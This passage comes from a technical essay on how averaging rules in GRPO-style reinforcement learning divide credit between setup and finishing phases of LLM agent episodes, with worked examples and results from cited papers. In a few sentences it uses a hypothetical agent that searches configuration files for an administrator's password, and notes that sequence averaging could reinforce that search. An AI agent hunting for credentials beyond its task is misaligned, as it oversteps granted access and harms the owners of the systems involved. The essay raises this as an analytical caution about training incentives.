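| 0 | 0; 0.25 | 0; 0.167 | 0; 0.025 |
| 300 | 0.15; 0.10 | 0.20; 0.133 | 0.0375; 0.025 |
| 800 | 0.20; 0.05 | 0.40; 0.10 | 0.10; 0.025 |

Sequence averaging fixes the episode's total at 0.25, so a longer setup takes its weight from the finish. For a setup of $s$ tokens and a finish of $f$ tokens, the totals are

$$W_{\text{setup}}=\frac{\hat A}{G}\cdot\frac{s}{s+f},\qquad W_{\text{finish}}=\frac{\hat A}{G}\cdot\frac{f}{s+f}.$$

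As the setup gets longer, its total reinforcement rises, though never above 0.25, and each step in it receives less. Going from 300 to 800 setup tokens makes the setup 2.7 times as long but raises its total by only a third, because the weight of each token falls from 0.0005 to 0.00025.

Under constant normalization, each additional setup token adds 0.000125 to the setup's total without reducing any other token's contribution. The finish's total stays at 0.025 regardless of the setup's length.

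Under token averaging, the extra setup tokens enlarge the shared denominator, which lowers the weight of every token in the group by the same proportion. The finish drops from 0.167 to 0.10, so token averaging seems to fall in between, but the finish keeps the same weight relative to the other attempts. When the denominator covers a whole batch, even the absolute change is very small. In a batch of 512 episodes that average 500 tokens, an extra 800 tokens would raise the count by 0.3 percent.

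### The unbiased update

Constant normalization without dividing by the standard deviation is unbiased, so its weights can serve as a reference. But the constant $C$ is arbitrary, and its value affects how large a weight counts as normal.

Suppose we set $C$ to the group's mean length of 500 and use advantages of ±1 for both rules. The reference weight is then 0.0005 for every token, ignoring the sign. Under sequence averaging, the setup tokens get half that weight, and the tokens of the short success get two and a half times as much. If we set $C$ to 1,000, the reference weight is 0.00025. The setup tokens then get exactly the reference weight, and the tokens of the short success get five times as much. The sequence-averaged update is the same in both cases, but it appears to dilute the setup when $C$ is 500 and to amplify the short success when $C$ is 1,000.

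Measuring the setup's share of the group's absolute weight avoids this problem, because the constant cancels. Sequence averaging multiplies this share by the group's mean length divided by the episode's own length (500/1,000), which halves it from 40 percent to 20.

That factor can also exceed 1. Suppose the two failures had each run for 3,000 tokens, so that the mean length is 1,800. The 800 setup tokens would still have 20 percent of the absolute weight under sequence averaging, but only 11 percent under constant normalization. Sequence averaging would amplify the same setup by a factor of 1.8, just because the failures were longer. So a long setup is diluted when its episode is longer than the group's average, and failed episodes that run to the token limit can raise that average considerably.

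Token averaging divides reinforcement within a group in the same proportions as constant normalization does. But it can reduce the reinforcement per token on tasks that require a long setup in every attempt, if the program divides by each group's own token count.

The reference is also limited because its equal weights for setup and finish come from GRPO's baseline, and other unbiased updates weight the two phases differently. Liu and colleagues' derivation allows the baseline to depend on the prompt and all tokens so far. A common choice is the expected reward from the current state, which PPO's value network is trained to estimate.

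For example, suppose an agent solves a task in half of its attempts overall, but in 90 percent of those where it gets the test suite running. With this baseline, a successful episode gives its first setup token an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and its finishing tokens 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. With the overall success rate as the baseline, all of these tokens get 0.5. Both baselines give the same expected gradient, so a single episode's weights don't measure how much each phase contributed to the success, even when the update is unbiased.

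### Tokens and decisions

A token's update depends on both its weight and its score. The score is close to zero if the model was almost certain to choose that token.

The calculation is simplest for the logits, the numbers that a model assigns to all possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. If the model sampled a token with probability $\pi$, the score has an entry of $1-\pi$ for that token and minus the probability of each alternative. The alternatives' probabilities also add up to $1-\pi$. For a token with weight $w$, the absolute entries of the gradient therefore sum to

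$$2\,|w|\,(1-\pi).$$

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) proves this formula for DAPO. A token with a probability of 0.5 gets a gradient of size $|w|$, while one with a probability of 0.999 gets $0.002\,|w|$, which is 500 times smaller. Once an agent has typed the first half of a familiar file name, the remaining tokens have probabilities close to 1, so reinforcing them changes very little.

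Suppose the 800-token setup and the 200-token finish each contain 16 real decisions with a probability of 0.5, and all other tokens have a probability of 0.999. Adding up the sizes of the token gradients gives about $17.6\,|w|$ for the setup and $16.4\,|w|$ for the finish. The setup has 80 percent of the episode's weight but only 52 percent of this sum. (The sum ignores that gradients from different tokens can reinforce or cancel one another, so it only roughly indicates how much the model learns.)

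Measurements on mathematical reasoning suggest that few tokens involve a real choice. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at each position in more than a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's answers to AIME problems. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, so the next token was practically certain. Only 20 percent had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. These uncertain tokens were often words such as "however" or "suppose", where the reasoning could take a new direction.

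They then trained models with DAPO using only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. Their formula still divides by the number of all tokens, so four fifths of the total weight is dropped. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks nevertheless rose from 66.6 to 70.7 percent for the Qwen3-32B base model and from 53.7 to 54.2 percent for the 8-billion-parameter one. Training on the other 80 percent of tokens gave much worse results. Tokens that carry a large share of the weight can therefore contribute little to what a model learns.

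The trained models show a similar pattern. The Qwen Pilot Team let a base model answer AIME 2024 problems and replaced some of its tokens with choices from the version trained by reinforcement learning. Replacing about 10 percent was enough to match the trained model's accuracy when they selected tokens that training had made much less likely. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) likewise reports almost no difference between the base and trained models' predictions at most positions, often more than 80 percent and up to 98 percent of them. But it also found that, with DAPO, some of the largest changes occurred where the base model had been nearly certain.

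None of these three papers measured setup phases in agent episodes, which may contain more or fewer decisions than a mathematical proof. If the pattern carries over, the per-token weight at a few decision points matters more than the setup's total weight. Under sequence averaging, this weight also depends on how wordy the agent is. If the agent in our example takes the same actions but adds 300 predictable tokens to its setup by copying out an error message, the weight of every decision in the episode falls by 23 percent. Constant normalization leaves these weights unchanged.

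Unusual decisions get large gradients when they occur. Suppose an agent looks for a password in a configuration file in only one of twenty attempts, and a single token starts the search. If such an attempt succeeds, that token's gradient has size $1.9\,|w|$, 950 times that of a token with a probability of 0.999. But because the token rarely occurs, its average contribution per attempt is only $0.095\,|w|$, compared with $0.5\,|w|$ for a token with a probability of 0.5.

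Clipping also limits how much the probability of a rare setup step can rise in one round of sampling, whatever weight the averaging rule gives it. *DAPO* illustrates this with a token whose probability is 0.01. With the usual upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, successful episodes stop pushing the token up once it reaches 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. *DAPO* raises the limit to 1.28 for this reason.

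Researchers disagree on whether small updates for confident steps are a defect. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from a team at ByteDance, argues that confident, correct steps deserve strong reinforcement and that large updates from uncertain steps can make training unstable. Its method for long agent tasks amplifies the advantage of steps with low average entropy and reduces the advantage of uncertain ones. It also adds a bonus for steps that lead to more predictable situations. The paper reports better results than GRPO and DAPO on online shopping, household tasks in a text-based environment, and web research.

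This is nearly the opposite of what Wang, Yu and colleagues recommend, and both teams report gains. One team averages entropy over an entire step of reasoning and action, while the other measures it for each token. A step with low average entropy may still contain one uncertain token that the outcome depends on. How much weight routine preparation should receive is therefore an open question. Choosing among the three averaging rules does not settle it, because none of them accounts for the model's confidence.

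### When a correct output has to be long

An agent can sometimes find a shorter route to the same result, but in other tasks every complete answer is long. *Falcon Perception-HD* (Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to find all instances of a requested object in an image. The model lists them one at a time, giving each a centre, a box size and a mask that marks its outline, so an image with 500 objects needs about ten times as much output as one with 50. The reward subtracts 1 for each object the model misses and 0.3 for each false detection, including duplicates.

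The paper argues that sequence averaging would teach the model to find fewer objects. A token in an attempt that stops early can have about ten times the weight of a token in a complete list, so with equal advantages, each token in the short attempt gets a stronger update. The team therefore switched to constant normalization but kept the division by the group's standard deviation.

However, a larger weight favours short attempts only if their advantage is positive. Suppose an image contains 300 objects. One attempt finds 100 of them and stops, for a reward of −200. Another finds 250 and lists 20 duplicates, for a reward of −56. If these are the only two attempts, the short one has a negative advantage. Sequence averaging then discourages stopping early, because it pushes each token of the short attempt down 2.7 times as hard as it pushes each token of the long one up.

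The paper's derivation assumes that positive advantages are more common among short attempts at the start of training. This could be true if long attempts at that stage mostly repeat themselves, and the untrained model does produce many duplicates. But the paper gives no measurements to support the assumption, and it attributes much of the model's improvement on crowded images to negative advantages for attempts that miss objects.

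The team also trained a model with sequence averaging. This comparison changes only the averaging rule, so it is a cleaner test than the original comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO, because Dr. GRPO also dropped the standard deviation. The table shows F1 scores for images with at least 50 objects. F1 combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct.

| Objects in the image | Before reinforcement learning | Sequence averaging | Constant normalization |
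|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| 100–200 | 76.5 | 81.4 | 80.4 |
| 200–300 | 67.4 | 78.7 | 74.5 |
| More than 300 | 55.9 | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| Average | 69.6 | 75.5 | 76.2 |

Constant normalization leads by only 0.7 points on average. It is 8.6 points ahead on the most crowded images, as the argument predicts, but sequence averaging leads in the other three groups, and its lead grows from 0.4 to 4.2 points as the number of objects increases. If the length bias were the main cause, constant normalization should improve steadily relative to sequence averaging as outputs get longer.

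The range of output lengths is also unclear. Chaybouti and colleagues write that a complete list can exceed 30,000 tokens, but their training settings stop generation after 1,856. That limit rules out 30,000-token outputs during training. At three tokens per object, it still allows about 600 objects, so outputs could differ tenfold in length.

The comparison uses one run per rule, each at its best checkpoint, and other results in the paper suggest that scores on the most crowded images vary considerably. The paper's main model, which also uses constant normalization, scores 77.3 on these images, 7.5 points more than the comparison run with the same rule. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of switching the averaging rule.

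## When averaging encourages or discourages starting a setup phase

If an agent succeeds after a long setup phase, the update reinforces the setup under all three averaging rules. But some episodes that begin with setup fail, and their updates make the same steps less likely. The net effect on the agent's tendency to start a setup phase depends on the sum of these updates and on those from episodes that skipped setup, because reinforcing one option lowers the probability of the other.

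### The length-weighted value of an action

Suppose the agent begins by choosing an action $a$ with probability $\pi_a$, and each action has its own parameter. Let $w$ be the factor that the averaging rule applies to the episode, which is $1/L$ for sequence averaging and a constant for constant normalization. Leaving out the standard deviation, we can define the length-weighted value of an action as

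$$V_w(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[w(R-b)\mid a\big].$$

As in the three-episode task, the expected update to the action's parameter is

$$\pi_a\Big(V_w(a)-\sum_{a'}\pi_{a'}V_w(a')\Big).$$

An action gains probability if its value is above the average over all actions, even if both are negative. For groups of attempts at one task, the baseline $b$ is effectively the task's expected reward $J$, and the factor $(G-1)/G$ appears in front as before. The same formula applies to a later decision if the expectation covers only the episodes that reach that decision.

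If every episode with setup has one length and every episode without it has another, sequence averaging still favours the better option. Let $\pi$ be the probability of setup, $J_s$ and $J_n$ the success rates with and without it, and $w_s$ and $w_n$ the two weights. Since $J=\pi J_s+(1-\pi)J_n$, the difference between the two values is

$$V_w(\text{setup})-V_w(\text{no setup})=(J_s-J_n)\big[(1-\pi)w_s+\pi w_n\big].$$

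The bracket is always positive, so length affects only the speed of learning. For example, suppose setup episodes take 1,000 tokens and succeed 60 percent of the time, episodes without setup take 200 tokens and succeed 50 percent of the time, and the agent chooses each equally often. The values are +0.00005 for setup and −0.00025 for skipping it. The agent therefore still learns to choose setup, even though long successes get small weights. Five sixths of the difference between the two values comes from discouraging episodes without setup.

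This result requires the task's own mean as the baseline. Schwab gives a counterexample for methods that sample one attempt per task and subtract the mean reward of the whole batch. In a quarter of the tasks, the agent chooses equally often between a ten-step action that succeeds 25 percent of the time and a one-step action that succeeds 50 percent of the time. It always succeeds at the remaining tasks, so the batch mean is 0.84. Both actions score below that mean, but dividing by length shrinks the penalty for the long one. The expected advantage divided by length is −0.06 for the long action and −0.34 for the short one, so the update favours the worse action. With the task's own mean of 0.375, the values would be −0.0125 and +0.125. GRPO avoids this problem by comparing attempts at the same task.

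### Two setups that succeed half the time

Lengths usually vary between episodes that begin with the same action. The value then has two parts:

$$V_w(a)=\mathbb{E}[w\mid a]\,(J_a-b)+\mathrm{Cov}(w,R\mid a).$$

The first part compares the action's success rate $J_a$ with the baseline. The covariance adds a bonus if the action's successes tend to be shorter than its failures, and a penalty if they tend to be longer.

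Two invented cases show how much this can matter. In both, the agent succeeds half the time with or without setup, and the baseline is 0.5. Episodes without setup all have the same length, so their successes and failures cancel under sequence averaging, and skipping setup has a value of zero. Successful episodes with setup take 1,000 tokens.

In the first case, failed setup episodes drag on for 4,000 tokens. The value of setup is

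$$0.5\cdot\frac{0.5}{1000}-0.5\cdot\frac{0.5}{4000}\approx+0.00019.$$

In the second, the setup crashes early and failed episodes end after 200 tokens:

$$0.5\cdot\frac{0.5}{1000}-0.5\cdot\frac{0.5}{200}=-0.001.$$

Sequence averaging encourages setup in the first case and discourages it in the second, although setup doesn't change the success rate in either. With weights that don't depend on length, the value is zero in both cases.

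The last column of the table shows the success rate above which sequence averaging would reinforce a rarely chosen setup, if the agent succeeded half the time without it. With equal weights, the threshold is 50 percent in both cases.

| Length of failed setup episodes | Value of setup, sequence averaging | Value of setup, equal weights | Success rate needed under sequence averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
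| 4,000 tokens | +0.00019 | 0 | 20% |
| 200 tokens | −0.001 | 0 | 83% |

An agent that looks for an administrator's password resembles the second case if it gives up as soon as it finds that the file is protected. It resembles the first case if it keeps searching until it runs out of tokens. Sequence averaging could then reinforce the search even if searching lowered the success rate.

Token averaging has a weaker version of the same bias when its denominator covers few episodes. Suppose the program averages within groups of two, and episodes without setup take 500 tokens. In the first case, a successful setup episode and a failed one without setup total 1,500 tokens, while a failed setup episode and a successful one without setup total 4,500, so the pair that favours setup has three times the weight. In the second case, the totals are 1,500 and 700, so the pair that counts against setup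 has more weight.

Masking truncated episodes can introduce a bias under any of the rules. If the 4,000-token failures hit the token limit and the program masks them after computing the advantages, only the successful setup episodes remain. Setup then has a positive value even under constant normalization, though it still succeeds only half the time.

### Openings that several episodes share

In practice, the program sees only a few episodes of each task, and several may begin with the same tokens. A shared token has the same score in each episode, so only the weights need adding. The proposition by Fontana and colleagues states that an opening shared by a set $\mathcal{S}$ of episodes receives the combined weight

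$$W_{\mathcal{S}}=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}}\omega_i\hat A_i,$$

where $\omega_i$ contains the averaging factor and the probability ratio. If all episodes in the group share the opening, the sum is zero when $\omega_i$ is the same for each, but generally not with weights of $1/L_i$. This is why the group of four coding attempts had a combined weight of −0.00017 under sequence averaging.

If only some episodes share the opening, equal weights credit it in proportion to those episodes' mean reward minus the group's mean. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) argues more generally that overlapping episodes provide an implicit estimate of how good each shared step is.

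Suppose the 1,000-token success and the 200-token failure start with setup, while the other two attempts skip it. Each opening then has one success and one failure, so each has a combined weight of zero under token averaging. Under sequence averaging, the setup opening gets 0.00025 − 0.00125 = −0.001 and the other opening gets 0.00125 − 0.00042 = +0.00083, so this group would make the agent less likely to start with setup.

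One sampled group can change a token's probability even when the expected change is zero. Suppose all four attempts open with the same token, but the model could have chosen another that leads to the same distribution of lengths and rewards. This group lowers the probability of the token it sampled. Other groups open with the alternative and lower that token's probability instead. The two effects cancel in expectation, so the −0.00017 is just noise. Averaging has a lasting effect on the choice only if the options have different length-weighted values, as in the two cases above. If the model was certain to choose the opening token, the gradient of that token's log-probability is zero, and no weight can change that.

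A push on a token shared by successes and failures affects both in the same way, so most of the pressure toward shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones must come from tokens after the episodes diverge. Fontana and colleagues instead attribute that pressure to the pushes on shared tokens.

Shared openings seem to become more common during training. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* trained two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics, one with groups of 6 responses and the other with groups of 36, and measured the proportion of each response that overlapped with the opening of another response in its group. In both, this proportion rose sharply as validation reward levelled off. If an agent likewise settles into a standard setup routine, a larger part of each episode will receive these combined weights.

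### When the expected update lowers the success rate

With only two options and fixed lengths, sequence averaging always favours the better one. In an October 2026 paper, Schwab shows that this can fail with three options, using tasks small enough to calculate every expected update exactly.

In the main example, the model fails with probability 0.1, succeeds quickly with probability 0.1 and succeeds slowly with probability 0.8. The failure and the slow success take 100 steps, and the quick success takes one. Each outcome has its own parameter, and the expected reward is 0.9. The table compares the gradient of expected reward with the expected update under sequence averaging, and shows how the probabilities change per unit of step size.

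| Outcome | Gradient of expected reward | Update, sequence averaging | Resulting change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, 100 steps | −0.09 | −0.00189 | +0.00031 |
| Success, 1 step | +0.01 | +0.00901 | +0.00140 |
| Success, 100 steps | +0.08 | −0.00712 | −0.00171 |

The update lowers the failure's parameter but lowers the slow success's parameter almost four times as much. Probabilities depend on the parameters' relative values, so the failure becomes more likely. The angle between the update and the gradient of expected reward is about 103 degrees, compared with 23 degrees in the earlier three-episode task.

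To locate the harm, Schwab splits the expected update into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[w(R-J)S]=c\,\nabla J+J(1-J)(v_+-v_-).$$

Here $c$ is a positive number, $v_+$ is the covariance between inverse length and the score among the successes, and $v_-$ is the same covariance among the failures. In the example, the first part lowers the failure's parameter by 0.00189 and slightly raises those of both successes. The second part subtracts 0.0088 from the slow success's parameter and adds 0.0088 to the quick one's. This exchange lowers the expected reward because the slow success is eight times as likely as the quick one, so its parameter has eight times the effect.

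#### The threshold

The effect requires a large difference in length. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the probabilities of the failure, the quick success and the slow success, and let $\kappa$ be the length of the two slow outcomes divided by that of the quick one. With

$$A=(1-x)^2+y^2+z^2,\qquad Q=x(1-x)+y(1-y)-z^2,$$

a small step along the expected update lowers the success rate exactly when $Q<0$ and

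$$\kappa>1+\frac{A}{-yQ}.$$

For the probabilities in the example, the threshold is about 32.7, well below the actual ratio of 100. If $Q$ is zero or positive, the success rate rises regardless of the lengths. $Q$ is negative only when the slow success is common. For instance, when the failure and the quick success are equally likely, the slow success must account for more than about 58 percent of episodes. The risk is therefore greatest when an agent already solves most tasks by a long route and sometimes finds a much shorter one.

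Schwab checked the formula on a grid of 1,176 combinations of probabilities. With a ratio of 10 or less, the success rate never fell. It fell for 3 combinations at a ratio of 20, for 104 at 50 and for 156, or 13 percent, at 100. Across all possible probabilities, the lowest ratio at which the success rate can start to fall is about 18, so the fivefold differences in the coding example could not cause a reversal in a task of this form. Schwab notes that these counts do not measure how often the success rate would fall in real tasks.

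#### Other conditions and other ways of stepping

The split also explains the earlier result for tasks where all successes have one length and all failures have another, because both covariances are then zero. As with the earlier split, a second part shorter than the first would guarantee improvement, but in the example the second part is about five times as long as the first.

The type of step also matters. Schwab proves that a natural-gradient step, as used in the simplified model of response length, never lowers the success rate if the model can adjust each outcome's probability separately, each outcome always earns the same reward of 0 or 1, and the baseline is between 0 and 1. In the three-outcome example, a natural-gradient step would lower the failure's probability by 0.00189 per unit of step size instead of raising it.

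A language model's parameters each affect many outcomes, so training can't adjust every outcome separately. Schwab constructs a version of the example with a single parameter, which we can think of as thoroughness. Raising it makes the slow success more likely and the other two outcomes less likely, and raises the overall success rate. But the large weight on the quick success pushes the parameter down, so even a natural-gradient step lowers the success rate. If an agent's general tendency to prepare depends on shared parameters in this way, rewarding a few lucky shortcuts could weaken that tendency on tasks where preparing helps.

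#### A loss followed by a lead

The analysis describes one small training step, so Schwab also simulated longer training. The simulated agent handles three types of request and can complete a request directly, use a tool or revise its work. It initially completes 10 percent of requests directly, uses the tool for 80 percent and revises its work for 10 percent. Direct completion takes one step and always earns a reward of 1. Tool use and revision each take 50, 100 or 150 steps, depending on the request, and involve two further choices. Tool use earns the full reward if the agent makes both choices correctly, while revision earns little on most requests.

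He trained the agent with and without division by episode length, using 32 random seeds and 8,192 episodes per run. He scaled the steps so that the initial expected updates were equal in magnitude. The table shows the average results for batches of 32 episodes.

| | Without division by length | With division by length |
|---|---|---|
| Initial expected reward | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Change after 512 episodes | +0.021 | −0.004 |
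| Expected reward after 8,192 episodes | 0.955 | 0.971 |

At first, training with division by length lost reward, as the analysis predicted, but it then recovered and overtook the unbiased method. The results with batches of 64 were almost identical. Giving each type of request its own exact baseline didn't prevent the early loss, so GRPO's comparison within a task would probably not prevent it either. Dividing every update by the average length instead, which is similar to dividing by a constant, gave nearly the same results as not dividing at all.

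The design of the simulation probably explains the recovery. The shortest route is also perfectly reliable, so a bias towards it eventually helps. The same bias could do lasting damage in a case the simulation doesn't include, where direct completion succeeds on only some requests and the others need the tool.

The learning rate also affects which method has the higher average reward over the whole run. The method without division by length was ahead at half the original rate and behind at the normal and double rates. At all three rates, division by length led to an early loss of reward but a higher final reward.

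In principle, a team could check its own training for this problem. Schwab derives an unbiased estimate of whether the expected update raises or lowers the reward, using independent episodes from the current model. In the three-outcome example, the estimate has the correct sign 75 percent of the time with 32 episodes and 95 percent with 512. A simpler estimate that reuses the same episodes in every factor has the wrong sign on average for batches of 2 to 49 episodes. Both estimates require computing a separate gradient for each episode, which takes a lot of computation for a large model.

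The paper is a single-author preprint about small, constructed models, and Schwab acknowledges using generative AI for the analysis and the draft. The three-outcome example is easy to check by hand, but no experiment has yet shown the same reversal in a language model. Training also usually uses AdamW, which follows neither the plain gradient nor the natural gradient.

### A model that chooses between short and long answers

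The closest experiment with a language model is in *Thinkless*, by Fang, Ma and Wang (2025). They first taught DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to answer in two styles, with a short answer or a long chain of reasoning. The model starts each response with a control token that selects the style. A correct short answer gets a reward of 1, a correct long one slightly less, and a wrong answer −1.

With sequence averaging, the model stopped using the long mode. Within 120 updates, the number of long responses fell below 10 out of 1,024 per update. The model then chose short answers for both easy and hard questions.

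Fang and colleagues blame the division by length, which gives the control token of a long response a much smaller weight. The formula for two options shows that this can't be the whole explanation. A small weight slows the reinforcement of a successful long response, but failed short responses also strongly reduce the probability of the short mode. If lengths were fixed within each mode, the better mode would still become more likely on every question.

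However, division by length also changes how much each question counts. On AIME, one version of the model before reinforcement learning averaged 18,685 tokens in long mode and 3,977 in short mode. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, it averaged 2,363 and 441. If we treat these averages as fixed lengths and both modes as equally likely, the bracket in the two-option formula is almost nine times as large for GSM8K. Long reasoning raised accuracy by 23 percentage points on AIME but only 0.5 on GSM8K, so the small bonus for short answers could easily decide the choice on GSM8K. Easy questions could therefore teach the model a general preference for short answers before the hard ones had much influence. This is only a possible explanation, since these were test sets rather than the training data, and lengths vary within each mode.

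The remedy was to give the control token a fixed weight of 0.001, while still averaging the remaining tokens over the length of the response. The expected update to the choice of mode then depends only on the difference in mean reward between the two modes. With this change, the model used the long mode more at first and then less as its short answers improved. After training, it used long reasoning for all AIME problems, about half of MATH-500 problems and 13 percent of GSM8K problems.

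A team can treat the decision separately in this way only if it knows which token encodes that decision. In *Thinkless* it is always the first token, but an agent may enter a setup phase gradually, through a series of small choices.

Learning the decision faster is not always better. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.001, the model shifted between modes much sooner. Fang and colleagues warn that it may then stop giving short answers to questions it would soon have learned to answer briefly. The value of an action depends on how well the current model carries out the steps that follow, so a useful setup can have a low value early in training just because the agent hasn't yet learned to use what it prepared.

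### The choice to call a tool

*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (Kang, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with optional tools. The researchers trained vision-language models that could run Python code, search the web or zoom in on an image, but could also answer directly. Under GRPO, the models used a tool in 27 percent of attempts at the start, and the rate stayed between 20 and 35 percent throughout training.

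For each question, the team separated the attempts that used a tool from those that didn't. All the tool-using attempts failed on about 40 percent of the questions where the model tried a tool; the corresponding figure for attempts without tools was about 25 percent. When every tool-using attempt fails, the decision to call a tool gets a negative advantage if a direct answer succeeds and zero advantage if the direct answers all fail too, regardless of how long the attempts are.

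The comparison probably overstates the weakness of tools, because fewer attempts per question used them. At 27 percent, about two of every eight attempts used tools. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, two attempts would both fail 25 percent of the time, while six would all fail less than 2 percent of the time. The net push also includes the questions where tools succeeded, and it was probably small, since the rate of tool use hardly changed.

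The AXPO method keeps the reasoning that led to a failed tool call and samples the call again. If any new attempt succeeds, the update rewards the original reasoning. This is more generous than judging the reasoning by its average result. If a tool call succeeds 20 percent of the time, at least one of four new attempts succeeds 59 percent of the time. AXPO is therefore designed to favour starting a tool phase that the model can't yet complete reliably. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it improved average accuracy over nine benchmarks by 1.8 percentage points compared with GRPO.

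*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) argues that token averaging discourages tool use. Failed episodes tend to be longer, partly because the agent retries after a tool error, so token averaging gives them more influence than counting every episode equally would. The paper adds up the weights of all tool-call tokens in a batch and reports that this extra influence turned the total from positive to negative in 73.6 percent of batches.

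A negative total for tool calls doesn't necessarily make the agent less likely to call tools, because the total leaves out the alternatives. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its attempts. After a tool error, it succeeds 20 percent of the time if it tries again and 10 percent if it gives up on the tool. With a baseline of 0.5, the average advantage is −0.3 for trying again and −0.4 for giving up. On average, each additional retry makes the total more negative, yet the expected update shifts probability towards retrying because retrying has the higher average advantage.

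The paper's training run fits this reading. As the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model declined, the share of tool calls that ran successfully also fell, but the rate of tool use stayed broadly stable. The negative total may still have contributed to the decline, for example by making updates noisier, but it didn't make the agent stop using tools.

The proposed method, TACA, makes three changes. The first raises the advantages of all tool-call tokens by the same amount whenever their average is negative. The alternatives get no such increase, so this encourages tool calls whether or not they help. The second compares the mean reward of attempts that used a tool with that of attempts that answered directly, counting each attempt once, and uses the difference to adjust the training signal on the tokens that open a tool call or an answer. Because episode length doesn't affect this comparison,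 it measures which choice earns more reward more directly than the total weight does. The third trains the model to reproduce tool calls from earlier successful episodes. Together, they raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 4.61 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.61 for a 3-billion-parameter model.

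## Episodes made of many turns and tool calls

The length of a single answer is its number of tokens. The length of an agent episode is harder to measure because the model's turns alternate with replies from the environment, such as file listings, web pages and error messages. It could mean the number of tokens the model wrote, the number in the whole transcript, or the number of turns. Some of these choices shift credit between the setup phase and the rest of the episode.

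### What the program counts

Environment replies don't belong in the loss, because the model didn't choose them and their probabilities drop out of the policy gradient. Training programs therefore mask them, and the mask must also exclude them from the token count. Suppose an agent writes 4,000 tokens and reads 20,000 tokens of files and logs. If sequence averaging divides by 24,000 instead of 4,000, every token the agent wrote gets a sixth of its intended weight, and an agent that reads more during setup gets less reinforcement for the same decisions. With token averaging, the same mistake would shrink all weights in the batch by the same factor, and AdamW mostly cancels such a uniform change.

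A second problem is that the transcript of a long episode may not fit into the model's context window. Many agents therefore drop old replies or replace them with a summary. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes multi-turn training in which it masked the model's thoughts to keep the context from growing too large. After such a cut, the model generates its next turn from a context that differs from the full transcript, so one continuous sequence no longer records the model's input at each turn. The program can instead store one sample per turn, containing the context the model had and the text it generated.

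*AsyncWebRL* (2026) describes a training system for agents that operate websites by looking at them. According to the system's documentation, *Algorithm Design*, each turn becomes one row of the batch, labeled with its episode and group.

### Forty short turns and two long ones

Suppose an agent prepares its workspace in 40 turns of 50 tokens and then finishes the task in two turns of 1,000 tokens. Each phase contains 2,000 tokens. If the program treats the episode as one sequence, the setup phase gets 50 percent of the episode's weight under sequence averaging, token averaging and constant normalization.

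If the program stores one row per turn and applies sequence averaging to the rows, it averages over the tokens of each turn and then over turns. Every turn then has 1/42 of the episode's weight, and the 40 setup turns together have 40/42, or 95 percent. Each setup token has 1/2,100 of the weight, and each finishing token has 1/42,000, a twentieth as much.

| Unit of averaging | One setup token | One finishing token | Setup's share |
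|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episode, any of the three rules | 1/4,000 | 1/4,000 | 50% |
| Each turn, then over turns | 1/2,100 | 1/42,000 | 95% |

In this example, changing the unit moves 45 percent of the episode's weight from the finish to the setup, but switching among the three rules moves none of it as long as the unit is the episode. You can't tell the unit from a setting's name. For example, verl's `seq-mean-token-mean` averages over rows, and a row may be an episode in one program and a turn in another. Token averaging and constant normalization are safer because they use the same divisor for every token, so the setup keeps its 50 percent however the program stores the episode.

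Equal token weights are correct for maximizing expected reward, while averaging within turns gives more weight to tokens in short turns. For example, a token in a 50-token turn that chooses which package to install gets twenty times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token edit. Because the agent also decides how much to write, dividing by turn length repeats the bias of sequence averaging on a smaller scale. If the situation alone determined turn length, the unequal weights would be fairly harmless. An agent that could adjust its behaviour in each situation separately would still move towards the better option everywhere, only faster where turns are short.

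### Episodes with more turns

A program that averages within turns still has to combine turns from different episodes. Let $K_i$ be the number of turns in episode $i$ and $n_{ij}$ the number of tokens in its turn $j$. The program can average over the turns of each episode and then over the $G$ episodes, or it can pool all turns and average once. The per-token weights are

$$w_{ij}^{\text{nested}}=\frac{\hat A_i}{G\,K_i\,n_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}^{\text{pooled}}=\frac{\hat A_i}{n_{ij}\sum_m K_m}.$$

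Suppose the 42-turn success shares its group with a five-turn success. Nested averaging gives the two episodes equal total weight, so each turn of the short one counts 8.4 times as much as a turn of the long one. Pooling gives every turn equal weight, so the long episode has 89 percent of the pair's combined weight. The setup in the long episode has 48 percent of the combined weight under nested averaging and 85 percent under pooling. Pooling differs from nested averaging in the same way that token averaging differs from sequence averaging, with turns in place of tokens.

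*AsyncWebRL* starts from a version of GRPO that divides each episode's loss by its number of turns, $K_i$, but sums over the tokens within each turn. All tokens in an episode therefore keep equal weight, and setup stays at 50 percent. In WebGym, the training environment, failed episodes average 12.5 turns and successful ones 5.1, so dividing by $K_i$ gives a token in a typical success about 2.4 times the weight of one in a typical failure. *AsyncWebRL* divides by a constant, 10, instead.

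According to the documentation, the code divides the advantage by 10 and then takes the mean over all response tokens in the batch, which is ordinary token averaging with every weight divided by ten. The older setting divides by the number of turns before averaging over tokens, so an episode's total weight is proportional to its mean number of tokens per turn. An agent that writes 200 tokens per turn therefore has twice the total weight of one that writes 100, although *AsyncWebRL* describes this setting as giving all episodes the same total weight. *AsyncWebRL* also reports that responses get longer as an episode goes on, because the agent's written memory keeps growing, so long episodes have a larger total weight than short ones even under this setting.

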